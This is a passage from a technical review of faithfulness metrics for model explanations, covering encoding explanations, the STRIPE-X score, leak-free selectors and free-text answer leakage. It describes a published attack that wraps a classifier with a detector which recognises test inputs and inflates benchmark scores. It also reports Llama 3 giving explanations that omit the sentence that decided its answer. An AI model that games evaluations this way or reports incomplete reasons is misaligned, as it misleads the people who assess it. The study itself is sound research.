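| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 |
| Random order | 0.512 | 0.512 |

Plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. Grad-CAM easily beat it with a map for one class but did worse than it when the maps were averaged across classes. Grad-SAM, however, improved slightly with averaging. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from access to class information, not from a better way of explaining the model. The size of that part is uncertain because averaging can also damage a map. For instance, the averaged versions use absolute gradients instead of positive ones. Poolpol and colleagues also do not claim that their way of removing the class is the best.

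### Studying one class on purpose

Jethani and colleagues defend class-dependent methods for research that always concerns the same class. For example, a chemist looking for antibiotics may have a model that predicts whether a molecule will stop a bacterium from growing. Highlighting the parts of each molecule that raise this probability could help the chemist design better ones. Evidence against the outcome matters less here, since the chemist is not using the highlighting to judge how likely the outcome is.

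True-label leakage also disappears if the user selects the same class for every input, because the selection then carries no information about any particular label and Lemma 2 applies. In the coin example, always explaining label 1 produces the same highlights as explaining the predicted label, so the score is again −0.562. Mixed coins still look like a 75% case, which would mislead anyone who read the highlight as a forecast.

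To avoid that mistake, a user would have to compare the explanations for all classes, which means five heatmaps for each retinal image. Jethani and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, and they leave open how best to evaluate an explanation of a single class. iAUC is unsuitable for this because it rewards explanations that preserve the whole distribution.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) proposes metrics for narrower questions. One tests heatmaps that explain why a model chose class B over class A, by removing the highlighted regions and measuring how much they mattered for telling the two classes apart. Others cover questions about groups of classes, such as "Why a sports car and not another car?" All of these metrics alter the input, so the choice of fill may affect their results too.

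## A formal definition of encoding, and the STRIPE-X score

Researchers found the one-pixel digit codes and the missing troponin result by examining particular selectors. Puli and colleagues looked for a statistical property that all such cases share, so that a test could detect encoding without anyone working out the code. Their definition covers only methods that receive the input without the correct label.

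Suppose a method selects a set of features v, which have the values a in a particular input. The reader sees those values but also learns that the method chose v and not some other set. The explanation is encoding if, for some of the selections and values it produces with positive probability,

P(label | values a, and the method selected v) ≠ P(label | values a)

Encoding can occur only if the values shown leave some doubt about which features the method would select and if the selection changes the probability of the label.

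### Three coins

Suppose an input consists of three fair coins, x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1. The label y equals x1 if x3 = 1 and x2 if x3 = 0. An explanation shows only whichever of x1 and x2 determined the label. The table gives the probability that y = 1 when x1 = 1.

| What the reader knows | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 75% |
| x1 = 1, and the method selected x1 | 100% |
| x1 = 1, and the method selected x2 | 50% |

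The label y copies x1 half the time and x2 the other half, and x2 is 1 in half of the cases where y copies it. If we know only that x1 = 1, the probability that y = 1 is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But the method selects x1 only when x3 = 1, so the selection also reveals that y copies x1, which makes the label certain.

This explanation is also confusing. Two inputs can both have x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 and differ only in x3. The explanation shows x2 = 1 for the input with label 1, and x1 = 0 for the input with label 0. Neither explanation shows x3, so a reader can't tell why the labels differ.

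Showing x3 along with the deciding coin removes the encoding. A reader who sees x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 can infer from those values that the label is 1 and that the method had to select x1, so learning which coins it selected adds nothing. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". With a non-encoding explanation, the values shown predict the label exactly as well as the whole explanation does, and the explanation shows every informative input that influenced the selection.

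A non-encoding explanation can still be useless. A method that always shows x1 never encodes, because its choice is the same for every input, and neither would a method that always showed an irrelevant fourth coin. A non-encoding explanation may also be unfaithful to a particular model, since y can be the real label, as it is in EVAL-X.

The definition also covers less obvious codes. In one example from Puli and colleagues, a film review reads "The movie was not great" or "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great". A method could use "not great" to predict that the review is negative, then highlight "terrible" wherever it appears, because that word is stronger evidence of a negative review on its own. Even when "terrible" describes the reviewer's day, the choice to highlight it reveals that the film review is negative. Puli and colleagues also construct a model whose highest attention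 weight always falls on the deciding feature, never on the feature that determines which one decides. Encoding can therefore arise even when no selector has learned a code.

### How ROAR, FRESH and EVAL-X rank the explanations

The three-coin example is enough to show how existing metrics go wrong. The table gives the scores that ideal evaluation models would produce for four explanations.

| Coins shown | Encoding? | Best accuracy from the remaining coins (lower is better) | EVAL-X log-likelihood (higher is better) |
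|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding coin and x3 | no | 50% | 0 |
| Deciding coin only | yes | 50% | −0.288 |
| Always x1 | no | 75% | −0.562 |
| Always x3 | no | 75% | −0.693 |

ROAR scores an explanation by how badly a retrained network predicts the label from the remaining features. Once the deciding coin is removed, the other two coins don't help predict the label, even though x3 still indicates which coin was removed. The encoding explanation therefore gets the best possible ROAR score, tied with the explanation that also shows x3 and ahead of the two constant ones. This flaw is separate from the class information in ROAR's masks, and hiding the mask would not fix it.

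FRESH, as Puli and colleagues describe it, gives the same result. In their account, it deletes the selected features instead of masking them, then predicts the label from the rest. The original FRESH, which Jain and colleagues introduced for text in 2020, trains a new classifier on the selected words. That version would also give the encoding explanation a perfect score, because the coin the explanation shows always equals the label.

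EVAL-X does better, since Puli and colleagues prove that any explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score is non-encoding. An explanation reaches that score only if, for every input, the values it shows predict the label as well as the full input does. The choice of features then cannot add anything to the prediction, because it is computed from the full input. In the coin example, only the explanation that includes x3 reaches the maximum score of 0.

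Puli and colleagues call this weak detection. Strong detection would require every non-encoding explanation to score higher than every encoding one. EVAL-X doesn't meet this requirement because it scores the deciding coin above both constant explanations. The difference matters in practice because people usually want short explanations. If an explanation can show only one coin, it can't reach the maximum score, and the encoding explanation gets the highest EVAL-X score of those available.

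The guarantee also applies only to log-likelihood. When an ideal evaluation model sees the deciding coin, it gives the correct label a probability of 75%, so its accuracy is 100%, the same as with x3 visible. When Puli and colleagues scored their simulated explanations by accuracy or AUROC, several encoding explanations tied with the best non-encoding one. EVAL-X accuracies, such as those reported for digits and chest X-rays, can therefore reveal encoding when they are low but cannot rule it out when they are high.

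### How STRIPE-X is computed

STRIPE-X, which stands for "strongly information-penalized evaluator", subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

ENCODE-METER is the average mutual information between the label and the fact that the method selected these features, given the values shown. It is zero exactly when the explanation is non-encoding. The weight α sets how heavily encoding counts against an explanation. Puli and colleagues estimate the score in four steps:

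1. Train an EVAL-X model.
2. Run the explanation method on the data and record which features it selects for each input.
3. Train a second classifier to predict, from the values of a set of features, whether the method would select exactly that set. Sometimes give this classifier the label as well.
4. Compare its predictions with and without the label, using labels drawn from the EVAL-X model. The average KL divergence between the two predictions is the ENCODE-METER.

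In the coin example, a classifier given x1 = 1 puts the chance that the method selected x1 at 50%. If it is also given y = 1, the chance rises to 67%. If it is given y = 0 instead, the chance falls to zero, because x1 cannot have determined the label. These shifts average out to an ENCODE-METER of 0.216, measured with natural logarithms. Puli and colleagues set α to 20 in all their experiments, which would lower the score of the deciding coin from −0.288 to about −4.6. Any α above 1.9 would put it below the two constant explanations.

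A non-encoding explanation can never score worse than a guess based only on how common each label is, which scores −0.693 for two equally common labels. With ideal models, a STRIPE-X score below this cut-off is therefore proof of encoding.

The theorem behind STRIPE-X states that, for any encoding explanation, a large enough α will make its score lower than that of every non-encoding explanation. The less the explanation encodes, the larger α must be. With two equally common labels, an α of 20 is guaranteed to be enough only if the ENCODE-METER is above about 0.035. A larger α would detect weaker encoding, but it would also magnify estimation errors and could wrongly penalize explanations that do not encode.

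Strong detection is a debatable goal because it requires ranking a method that always shows an irrelevant coin above one that shows the deciding coin, even though the second gives the reader some evidence about the label. STRIPE-X is therefore more convincing as a way to detect encoding than as a way to rank explanations by usefulness.

The second classifier also has to be retrained for every explanation method. Puli and colleagues describe an alternative that trains a generative model once. The model fills in the hidden features with plausible values, and the explanation method runs again on each completed input to check whether it selects different features. This avoids retraining, but the result depends on how realistic the generated values are.

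### Cats, dogs and a colour that decides between them

To test the metrics on real images, Puli and colleagues built each image from four patches. The left half was blue or red, and the right half held two photographs, one above the other, each of a cat or a dog. The upper photograph determined the label if the left half was blue, and the lower one did if it was red. The colour therefore corresponds to x3, and the photographs correspond to x1 and x2.

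In the table below, higher is better for all three metrics. The ROAR column gives the loss of a retrained network, which is 0.69 when it can only guess.

| Explanation shows | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and deciding photograph | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Deciding photograph only | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
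| Patch that best matches the full prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, as a code for the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gives two encoding explanations the same score as the best non-encoding one. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first but places the same two encoding explanations above the constant one, which is also non-encoding. Only STRIPE-X places all three encoding explanations below both non-encoding ones and below the cut-off of −0.69.

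However, the margins are much smaller than they should be. With ideal models, the deciding photograph would score about −4.6 on STRIPE-X, the same as the deciding coin. Its actual score of −0.87 implies an ENCODE-METER of 0.023, about a tenth of the ideal value. The EVAL-X model was also inaccurate, since the colour and the deciding photograph fully determine the label and should have scored 0 instead of −0.34. STRIPE-X got the order right in this experiment, but a slightly worse estimate would have missed the code.

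Puli and colleagues also ran REAL-X on these images, limiting it to one patch. It chose the deciding photograph every time and never showed the colour. In a simulated version with five features and the same one-selection limit, it did this on at least 80% of inputs. REAL-X's two networks cannot develop a private code, but when it may select only one feature, the selection that scores best with its predictor is an encoding explanation.

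### A language model that leaves out the deciding sentence

The last experiment tested Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. Some ended with "that is it", and others with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. In the prompt, they explained how these endings worked and gave an example of each. They then asked Llama 3 for the sentiment and the words behind its answer, including all the words it had looked at.

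For a review that called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 selected only "hollow" as its explanation. When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". Its choice depended on the second sentence, but its explanation left that sentence out. Llama 3 did the same in more than 70% of the reviews.

Puli and colleagues computed STRIPE-X on the five most common selections, using fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small language model, as the evaluators. The explanations scored −0.497 on EVAL-X, well above the −0.69 of a blind guess, so they would have looked reasonably informative on that metric alone. But the ENCODE-METER was 0.114, which brought the STRIPE-X score down to −2.78.

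This is clear evidence that asking for a complete explanation does not guarantee one, but weaker evidence about how often language models encode, because the experiment used one model, one prompt and reviews written to a template. The prompt also asked for as few words as possible, which may have led Llama 3 to drop the second sentence. Someone who wanted non-encoding highlights could try prompts without that request and compare the STRIPE-X scores.

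### Label leakage and feature leakage

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines two kinds of leakage. A selector has label leakage if knowing which features it selected changes the probability of the label, given the values shown. This is essentially the definition of encoding, except that it also applies to selectors that use the correct label. A selector has feature leakage if knowing which features it selected changes the probabilities of the values it left out.

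A selector can have feature leakage without encoding. Suppose a fourth coin has no connection to the label, and the selector shows x1 when that coin is heads and x2 when it is tails. The choice reveals how the fourth coin landed but nothing about the label. Puli and colleagues deliberately allow such cases. Oosterhuis and colleagues rule them out because an explanation that hides a feature should not also reveal its value. They add that features usually correlate with labels, so leaking information about one tends to leak information about the other.

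Their own example shows how much a selection can carry. Two independent coins, each 0 or 1, add up to the label:

| Coins | Label | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | first coin = 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | second coin = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | second coin = 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | nothing |

Each explanation, including the empty one, occurs for only one input, so a predictor given the code can recover both coins and the label, even though the selector hides 62.5% of the values.

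Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values that selection shows, and not on hidden values or the label. A selector that shows x3 and the deciding coin meets this condition, because x3 alone determines the choice and the reader can see x3.

Their selector, SUWR, meets this condition by uncovering features in sequence. It starts with every feature hidden. At each step, it uses only the values it has already uncovered to decide whether to stop and, if not, which features to uncover next. It cannot hide a feature again once it has uncovered it. In the coin example, SUWR could uncover x3 first and then the coin it points to. The order of these steps also gives the reader an account of how the prediction developed.

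### What leak-free selection costs

SUWR must choose its first feature without seeing any of the input. It can learn which feature is most useful on average, but it cannot adapt that choice to each input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this is unavoidable when a selector may show only one feature and every combination of feature values is possible. In the coin example, this limits accuracy to 75%, while the encoding explanation allows 100%.

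SUWR never hides a feature once it has uncovered it, so any uninformative features it uncovers stay in the explanation. It also runs its selector once per step, which is slow for inputs with many features. For pictures of clothing, Oosterhuis and colleagues had it uncover nine pixels at a time.

Blind selection is not always necessary to avoid leakage. Suppose every photograph contains exactly one goldfish, which fits inside one of four blocks. A selector that looks at the whole photograph and shows only the block with the fish has no leakage, because any other photograph with the same block would produce the same selection. SUWR might have to uncover several blocks of empty water before it finds the fish. Its guarantee is therefore stricter than the definition requires when the visible features constrain the hidden ones, as they often do in images.

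SUWR lost little predictive performance in the experiments. On three synthetic datasets in which one feature determined which others mattered, it predicted held-out labels better than L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet. Oosterhuis and colleagues suggest that leakage gives the other methods more ways to overfit.

Another of their experiments tested for leakage directly. They gave every method all 1,024 possible combinations of ten binary features and calculated the best performance a leak-free selector could achieve with any given number of features. All four existing methods beat this limit, which is impossible without leakage, while SUWR stayed within it. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on all ten. The coin example makes REAL-X's result less surprising, because an evaluation model that has learned no code can still predict every label correctly there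 from the deciding coin.

Such leaks can occur even when the predictor's input is restricted. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025), one network examines the whole image and chooses regions, and a second network receives only those regions. The choice of regions can still carry information about the hidden pixels. Without this restriction, attention can carry evidence from the rest of the image into the region that an explanation credits. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measures this related problem in several image classifiers.

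### Does REAL-X leak?

Neither definition seems to have been tested independently, but *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies a closely related failure. It calls a feature a switch if only the range it falls in matters, not its exact value. Troponin would be a switch if all that mattered was whether the result was normal. When a selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can leave out the switch whenever it falls in one range, and the predictor can infer that range from the omission.

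Ellinson and colleagues prove that such a pair can omit the switch at least as often as the switch falls in its most common range, without predicting any worse. On synthetic data where the two ranges were equally common, the pair could therefore omit the switch half the time. INVASE identified the switch as important for about 51% of inputs, L2X for about 58%, and REAL-X for all of them. Ellinson and colleagues conclude that REAL-X avoids leakage, which contradicts both Puli and colleagues and Oosterhuis and colleagues.

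The experiments themselves are compatible. Oosterhuis and colleagues also found that REAL-X always selected the switch on this kind of data when it could select as many features as it needed. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it left the switch out. A selector can therefore pass a test for switch features and still encode when it is limited to fewer features.

Ellinson and colleagues' method, also called Hide&Seek, replaces each unselected feature with a random value drawn from the data instead of a fixed blank. This makes it harder for the predictor to detect which features the selector chose, and Hide&Seek identified the switch almost every time. But a person who reads the explanation still sees which features it selected. If a user limited Hide&Seek to one feature, the selection could reveal a hidden switch to that person even if the predictor did not detect it.

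## Inflating faithfulness scores on purpose: two attacks on text benchmarks

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, first released in 2023, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues tested how far they could raise faithfulness scores without improving the explanations. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Unlike L2X and REAL-X, which were not built to fool a metric, their two attacks were. The first inflates comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and the second keeps EVAL-X from detecting highlights that encode the predicted label.

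### A model that recognises the test

To compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency, a tester runs the model on the full text, on the highlight alone and on the remainder without the highlight. The last two do not read like ordinary text, so another network can learn to recognise them. Hsia and colleagues build the attack in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and highlight the top-scoring 10% of tokens in every training text.
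2. Train a second network, the case detector, to tell complete texts, highlights and remainders apart, and to tell which label the classifier gave the original text. With two labels there are five cases.
3. If the detector reports a complete text, return the classifier's normal output.
4. If it reports a highlight from a positive text, return 100% for "positive". If it reports the remainder of a positive text, return 0%. Treat negative texts the same way.

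For the film review from the first section, the highlight is still "superb" and "moved", and the wrapped model still outputs 0.90 for the full text. But it outputs 0 instead of 0.30 for the remainder and 1 instead of 0.85 for the highlight. This raises comprehensiveness from 0.60 to 0.90 and improves sufficiency from 0.05 to −0.10, the best possible values for a model that is 90% confident.

The detector has to infer the original label from the remaining text. If a highlight misses important words, they stay in that text and make the label easier to infer. An incomplete highlight, which comprehensiveness should penalise, can therefore make the attack easier.

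### Scores before and after

Hsia and colleagues ran the attack with BERT models on five of the ERASER datasets. The table shows two of them, Movies (film reviews) and BoolQ. They reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table keeps the original sign, so lower sufficiency is better.

| Highlight | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, sufficiency | BoolQ, comprehensiveness | BoolQ, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
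| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.01 → −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 |
| Random words | – | – | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The table omits the results for random words on Movies because the published figures are identical to those for BoolQ and cannot be right. A sufficiency of −0.12 would require the model's average confidence on complete texts to be 88% or less, but the other Movies results imply about 99%.

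Comprehensiveness rose for every method on all five datasets. Sufficiency barely moved on Movies, where the ordinary classifier was already 89% to 99% confident when shown only the highlights from the three methods in the table. It got slightly worse in a few cases, probably because the detector made mistakes. The detector's accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 99.8%. It was highest for LIME on BoolQ, where comprehensiveness and sufficiency together almost reached their theoretical limit. Also on BoolQ, random words scored 0.65 for comprehensiveness on the wrapped model, compared with 0.09 for the best method on the ordinary model.

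The classifier's F1 score stayed the same on Movies and BoolQ and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other datasets. The detector recognised 99% of complete texts on average, so attributions computed from the complete text should hardly change either. This is less certain for LIME, which also runs the model on texts with words missing. The detector might misclassify some of these as test inputs and change the outputs that LIME relies on.

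### One explanation, two scores

The attack shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on both the explanation and the model's response to damaged text. A developer can change that response without changing the explanation. Rescaling the scores as Edin and colleagues propose would not help. With a perfect detector, the highlight already gets the highest comprehensiveness possible on that model, so its normalised score would also be perfect.

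The wrapped model really does drop to zero when the highlight is missing, but the rule that causes this drop plays no part when the model reads a complete review. The highlight is supposed to explain that reading, so the drop is not evidence that the new scores are correct.

The attack requires control over the model, so it doesn't threaten a comparison of several attribution methods on one ordinary classifier. Comparisons between models are more vulnerable. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses both metrics to study how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of their explanations. Removing layers isn't an attack, but it may also change how a model reacts to missing words, and the scores cannot separate the two effects. Sun counts changed predictions instead of changes in confidence, and a wrapped model with a perfect detector would also get the maximum score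 on that version.

### Codes that pass EVAL-X

EVAL-X catches the coin-flip code for diseases A and B because "heads" is not evidence for either disease. A code can avoid this problem by using words that are themselves evidence for the label. The first code that Hsia and colleagues tried takes the classifier's prediction and highlights the words most typical of it, ranked by

frequency of the word in texts with the predicted label / frequency in texts with other labels

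Suppose "superb" is eight times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and "wanders" is four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. For the review above, a one-word highlight would be "superb" if the classifier predicted "positive" and "wanders" if it predicted "negative". The method uses only the classifier's prediction, so a classifier that judged reviews by their length would get the same highlights as one that relied on "superb" if both made the same predictions.

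The second code uses EVAL-X itself. Someone with access to its weights can look for a single word that makes EVAL-X output the predicted label. Someone without access can train several copies of EVAL-X from different random starting points, since the training procedure is simple and the data are the classifier's own training set. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies and chose the words by majority vote among them.

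Jethani and colleagues had suggested that encoding would cause a sharp drop from the original accuracy to EVAL-X's accuracy. Hsia and colleagues set the cutoff at a 10% drop, apparently meaning percentage points. The classifier's accuracy on Movies was 92.5%, so a code goes undetected if EVAL-X's accuracy is at least 82.5%. AUROC has a similar cutoff.

| Tokens shown | Typical words: accuracy | Typical words: AUROC | Majority vote: accuracy | Majority vote: AUROC |
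|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 0.692 | 84.0% | 0.930 |
| 10 | 83.7% | 0.912 | 80.0% | 0.916 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.929 | 83.0% | 0.907 |
| 100 | 92.4% | 0.935 | 91.0% | 0.925 |

The typical-word code passes with ten tokens, but its accuracy varied by about 5 points across five training runs of EVAL-X, so it would probably have failed in some runs. With 50 tokens, it passes by a wide margin. Majority voting passes on both measures with 50 tokens or more. It also passes with one token, where the accuracy used for comparison is 89.0%, but fails with ten.

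These codes show that encoding can easily get past EVAL-X on real text. They are less misleading than L2X's single pixels, because "superb" is real evidence that a review is positive. But they show only evidence for one side, and they would look just as good for a classifier that ignored every highlighted word. STRIPE-X is designed to penalise such codes, but its second classifier would be hard to train when almost every review gets a different selection.

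### Drift without cheating

Few researchers would submit a rigged model, but a metric can fail without one. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that researchers validate a score on the systems that exist at the time. If developers then build new systems mainly to raise that score, the validation does not cover them. Hsia and colleagues add that benchmarks exist to encourage this kind of effort. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet took real advances in computer vision, and they argue that a good explanation metric should reward effort in the same way.

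In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2021) openly trained classifiers to score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They wanted models that relied on the highlighted words and still predicted accurately. The table shows some of their results on SST, a collection of short film-review excerpts. Each trained classifier learned to score well with the kind of highlight named in its row.

| Classifier and highlight | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
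|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Trained on the metrics, Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Trained on the metrics, random words | 0.171 | 0.327 |
| Trained on the metrics, words people marked | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Trained on the metrics, words people did not mark | 0.242 | 0.357 |

After this training, random words had higher comprehensiveness than Integrated Gradients had on the ordinary classifier. The words people left unmarked scored about as well as the ones they marked. A classifier can't learn to depend on words that will be picked at random in a new text, but it can learn to lose confidence whenever words are missing. That would explain why sufficiency is poor in the same rows of the table, since keeping only the highlighted words also removes words from the text. If so, the training unintentionally produced a weak version of what the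 case detector was designed to do. The table has no score for random words on the ordinary classifier, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Training on one metric can also harm the other. Chan and colleagues trained another version of the model with human highlights as an additional target. With comprehensiveness as its only faithfulness goal, it scored 0.350 on that metric, but its sufficiency score was 0.310, worse than the ordinary classifier's. With both metrics as goals, it scored 0.302 on comprehensiveness and 0.113 on sufficiency.

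Optimising only the explanation seems safer. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) left an ordinary SST classifier unchanged and searched for the word ranking with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their beam search, which kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step, scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness (higher is better) and 0.020 on sufficiency (lower is better), compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME. It also took slightly less time than LIME.

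They then looked for signs of Goodhart's law and found few. On four other removal metrics, the search beat LIME on two and lost on two. When they added random noise to the rankings, its scores fell only slightly faster than those of other methods. It was also competitive on datasets altered so that planted words determined the label. The first two checks use the same classifier's responses to missing words, so these checks could share a bias with the target metrics, but the planted words provide independent evidence.

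Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts a metric would use an explanation that doesn't maximise it. Scoring well on some metrics doesn't even require searching for such an explanation. Sarpong and Commey note that methods designed so that their scores add up to the change in the model's output, such as Integrated Gradients, trivially pass a metric that checks for this property.

### Methods that train on the metrics

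Researchers now optimise these metrics routinely. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) generate explanations with many existing methods and discard any that score poorly on one of ten faithfulness metrics. They then train a network on the remaining explanations and on an objective derived from the metrics. The network came first or tied for first on all 12 tasks when ranked on the same ten metrics. This shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence of faithfulness.

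They also prove that a single explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics if a certain ideal list of scores exists. Even one of the toy models from Edin and colleagues, 0.7(a or b) + 0.3(c or d), has no such list, because no single ranking is best for both deletion and insertion. The best deletion order removes a and b first, since the output does not fall until both are gone. The best insertion order restores a and then c, since b adds nothing once a is present.

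The same conflict can appear in practice. In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) search for small sets of image regions that keep the model's output high, then start a full ranking with them. On one version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, this improved the insertion score from 0.668 to 0.685 but worsened the deletion score from 0.046 to 0.072. Both scores improved in some other experiments, so the conflict depends on the model and task. *PhaseWin* (2026) reduces the computation this kind of search needs.

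Grad-ELLM shows a milder mismatch between metrics. It ranked first on the corrected Soft-NC that Huang and Chan introduced alongside it, but second and third on an ordinary deletion test, and it did slightly worse on insertion. They attribute this to its dense maps, in which a little noise can change how the words are ranked.

Some recent papers state that an explanation can score well without being faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models on explanations it calls "pseudo-faithful" because they are more likely to pass a faithfulness test but may not be faithful. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trains and tests networks with several definitions of sufficiency and acknowledges that no single definition captures a model's behaviour.

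### Possible defences

The simplest defence against the first attack is for benchmark organisers to supply the model and let entrants submit only explanations. This isn't possible when the model is part of the proposal, as in UNIREX, but the organisers could also score random highlights on the submitted model. A high score would expose a model that reacts to any missing words, but not one whose detector responds only to the gaps left by a particular attribution method.

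Hase and colleagues recommend training models on randomly masked texts, but a dishonest developer can still add a detector for altered texts afterwards. More natural replacements for the missing words might prevent this, since Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may fail when altered texts look ordinary.

None of this prevents methods from being tuned to the metric. Zhou and Shah point out that a model taking an accuracy test doesn't see the correct label, whereas an attribution method has the input and the model, which are all it needs to calculate its own comprehensiveness score and adjust its answer. Keeping EVAL-X's weights secret would not solve this, because copies work almost as well and the typical-word code needs no evaluation model at all. The evaluator has to know something that the method cannot compute, such as which words a model was trained to rely on.

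## Free-text explanations that give away the answer: leakage-adjusted simulatability

An explanation written in sentences can state the answer outright, while a highlight can reveal it only through the words it selects. One question in CommonsenseQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, is what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. A language model that explains its choice with "because the answer is exhaustion" has only restated its output.

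Answer leakage matters because researchers usually score free-text explanations by simulatability, which is how well a simulator (a person or another model) can predict the model's output. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) defines the score as the simulator's accuracy with both the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. An explanation can get the best possible score by restating the answer.

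### How LAS works

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score called LAS that limits the reward for leaking. It has five steps:

1. Train a simulator to predict the outputs of the model under study. Hide the input or the explanation in some training examples, so that the simulator learns to use both.
2. For each test case, check whether the simulator predicts the output correctly from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both together.
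3. Put the case in the leaking group if the explanation alone was enough, and in the non-leaking group if it was not.
4. In each group, subtract the accuracy with the input alone from the accuracy with both.
5. Take the plain average of the two gains, however many cases each group contains.

In this invented example, the simulator can guess the output from the explanation alone in 80 of 100 cases:

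| Group | Cases | Correct from the input alone | Correct from input and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 70 | 78 | +0.10 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 8 | −0.20 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 86 | +0.04 |

The raw gain of +0.04 makes the explanations look helpful, but LAS is (0.10 − 0.20)/2 = −0.05, because the explanations mislead the simulator when they don't give the answer away.

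Hase and colleagues want to measure what the content of an explanation contributes, so they control for leakage instead of penalising it. They do not think that leaking makes an explanation bad. They estimate that human explanations leak in about 85% of cases on CommonsenseQA and about 97% on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

### Scores for people and models

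They used T5, a language model, both as the simulator and to build four explainers. Two were single networks that answered the question and wrote the explanation. One based its explanation on the question and its own answer, and the other used the question alone. The other two explainers each used one network to write explanations and a second to answer the question after reading them. The first network wrote a single explanation in one design and an explanation for each possible answer in the other. The table gives LAS in percentage points.

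| Source of explanation | SNLI, simulator accuracy | SNLI, LAS | CommonsenseQA, simulator accuracy | CommonsenseQA, LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36% | 4.31 | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| Single network, sees its answer | 99.97% | 4.34 | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| Single network, question only | 93.72% | −15.83 | 81.05% | −7.07 |
| Two networks, one explanation per answer | 99.84% | 6.74 | 88.53% | 10.32 |
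| Two networks, single explanation | 93.87% | 0.55 | 82.21% | 3.76 |

The network that saw its own answer was the easiest to simulate on both datasets. On SNLI, the simulator made only about three errors in 9,824 cases, yet the LAS was about the same as for human explanations. That score is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 8.5. On CommonsenseQA, the LAS was negative.

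Hase and colleagues also tried training explainers to help the simulator without leaking. For the network that saw its own answer, this reduced leakage on CommonsenseQA from 85.58% to 75.21% and raised LAS from −1.31 to 3.08, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

### Checks against human judgement

To test whether T5 is a reasonable substitute for a human simulator, three of the authors made the same predictions for 600 cases. Their results correlated with T5's at 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the LAS scores of individual cases. They recognised more leaks than T5 did, and could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 classed as non-leaking.

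Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate how well explanations supported the chosen answers. LAS did not predict these ratings well. The best predictor on both datasets was whether T5 could identify the answer from the explanation alone, so people tended to prefer explanations that leaked. This is only weak evidence against LAS, since the ratings measure plausibility, but it means we can't use ordinary ratings to test whether the correction for leakage works.

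### Two problems with the groups

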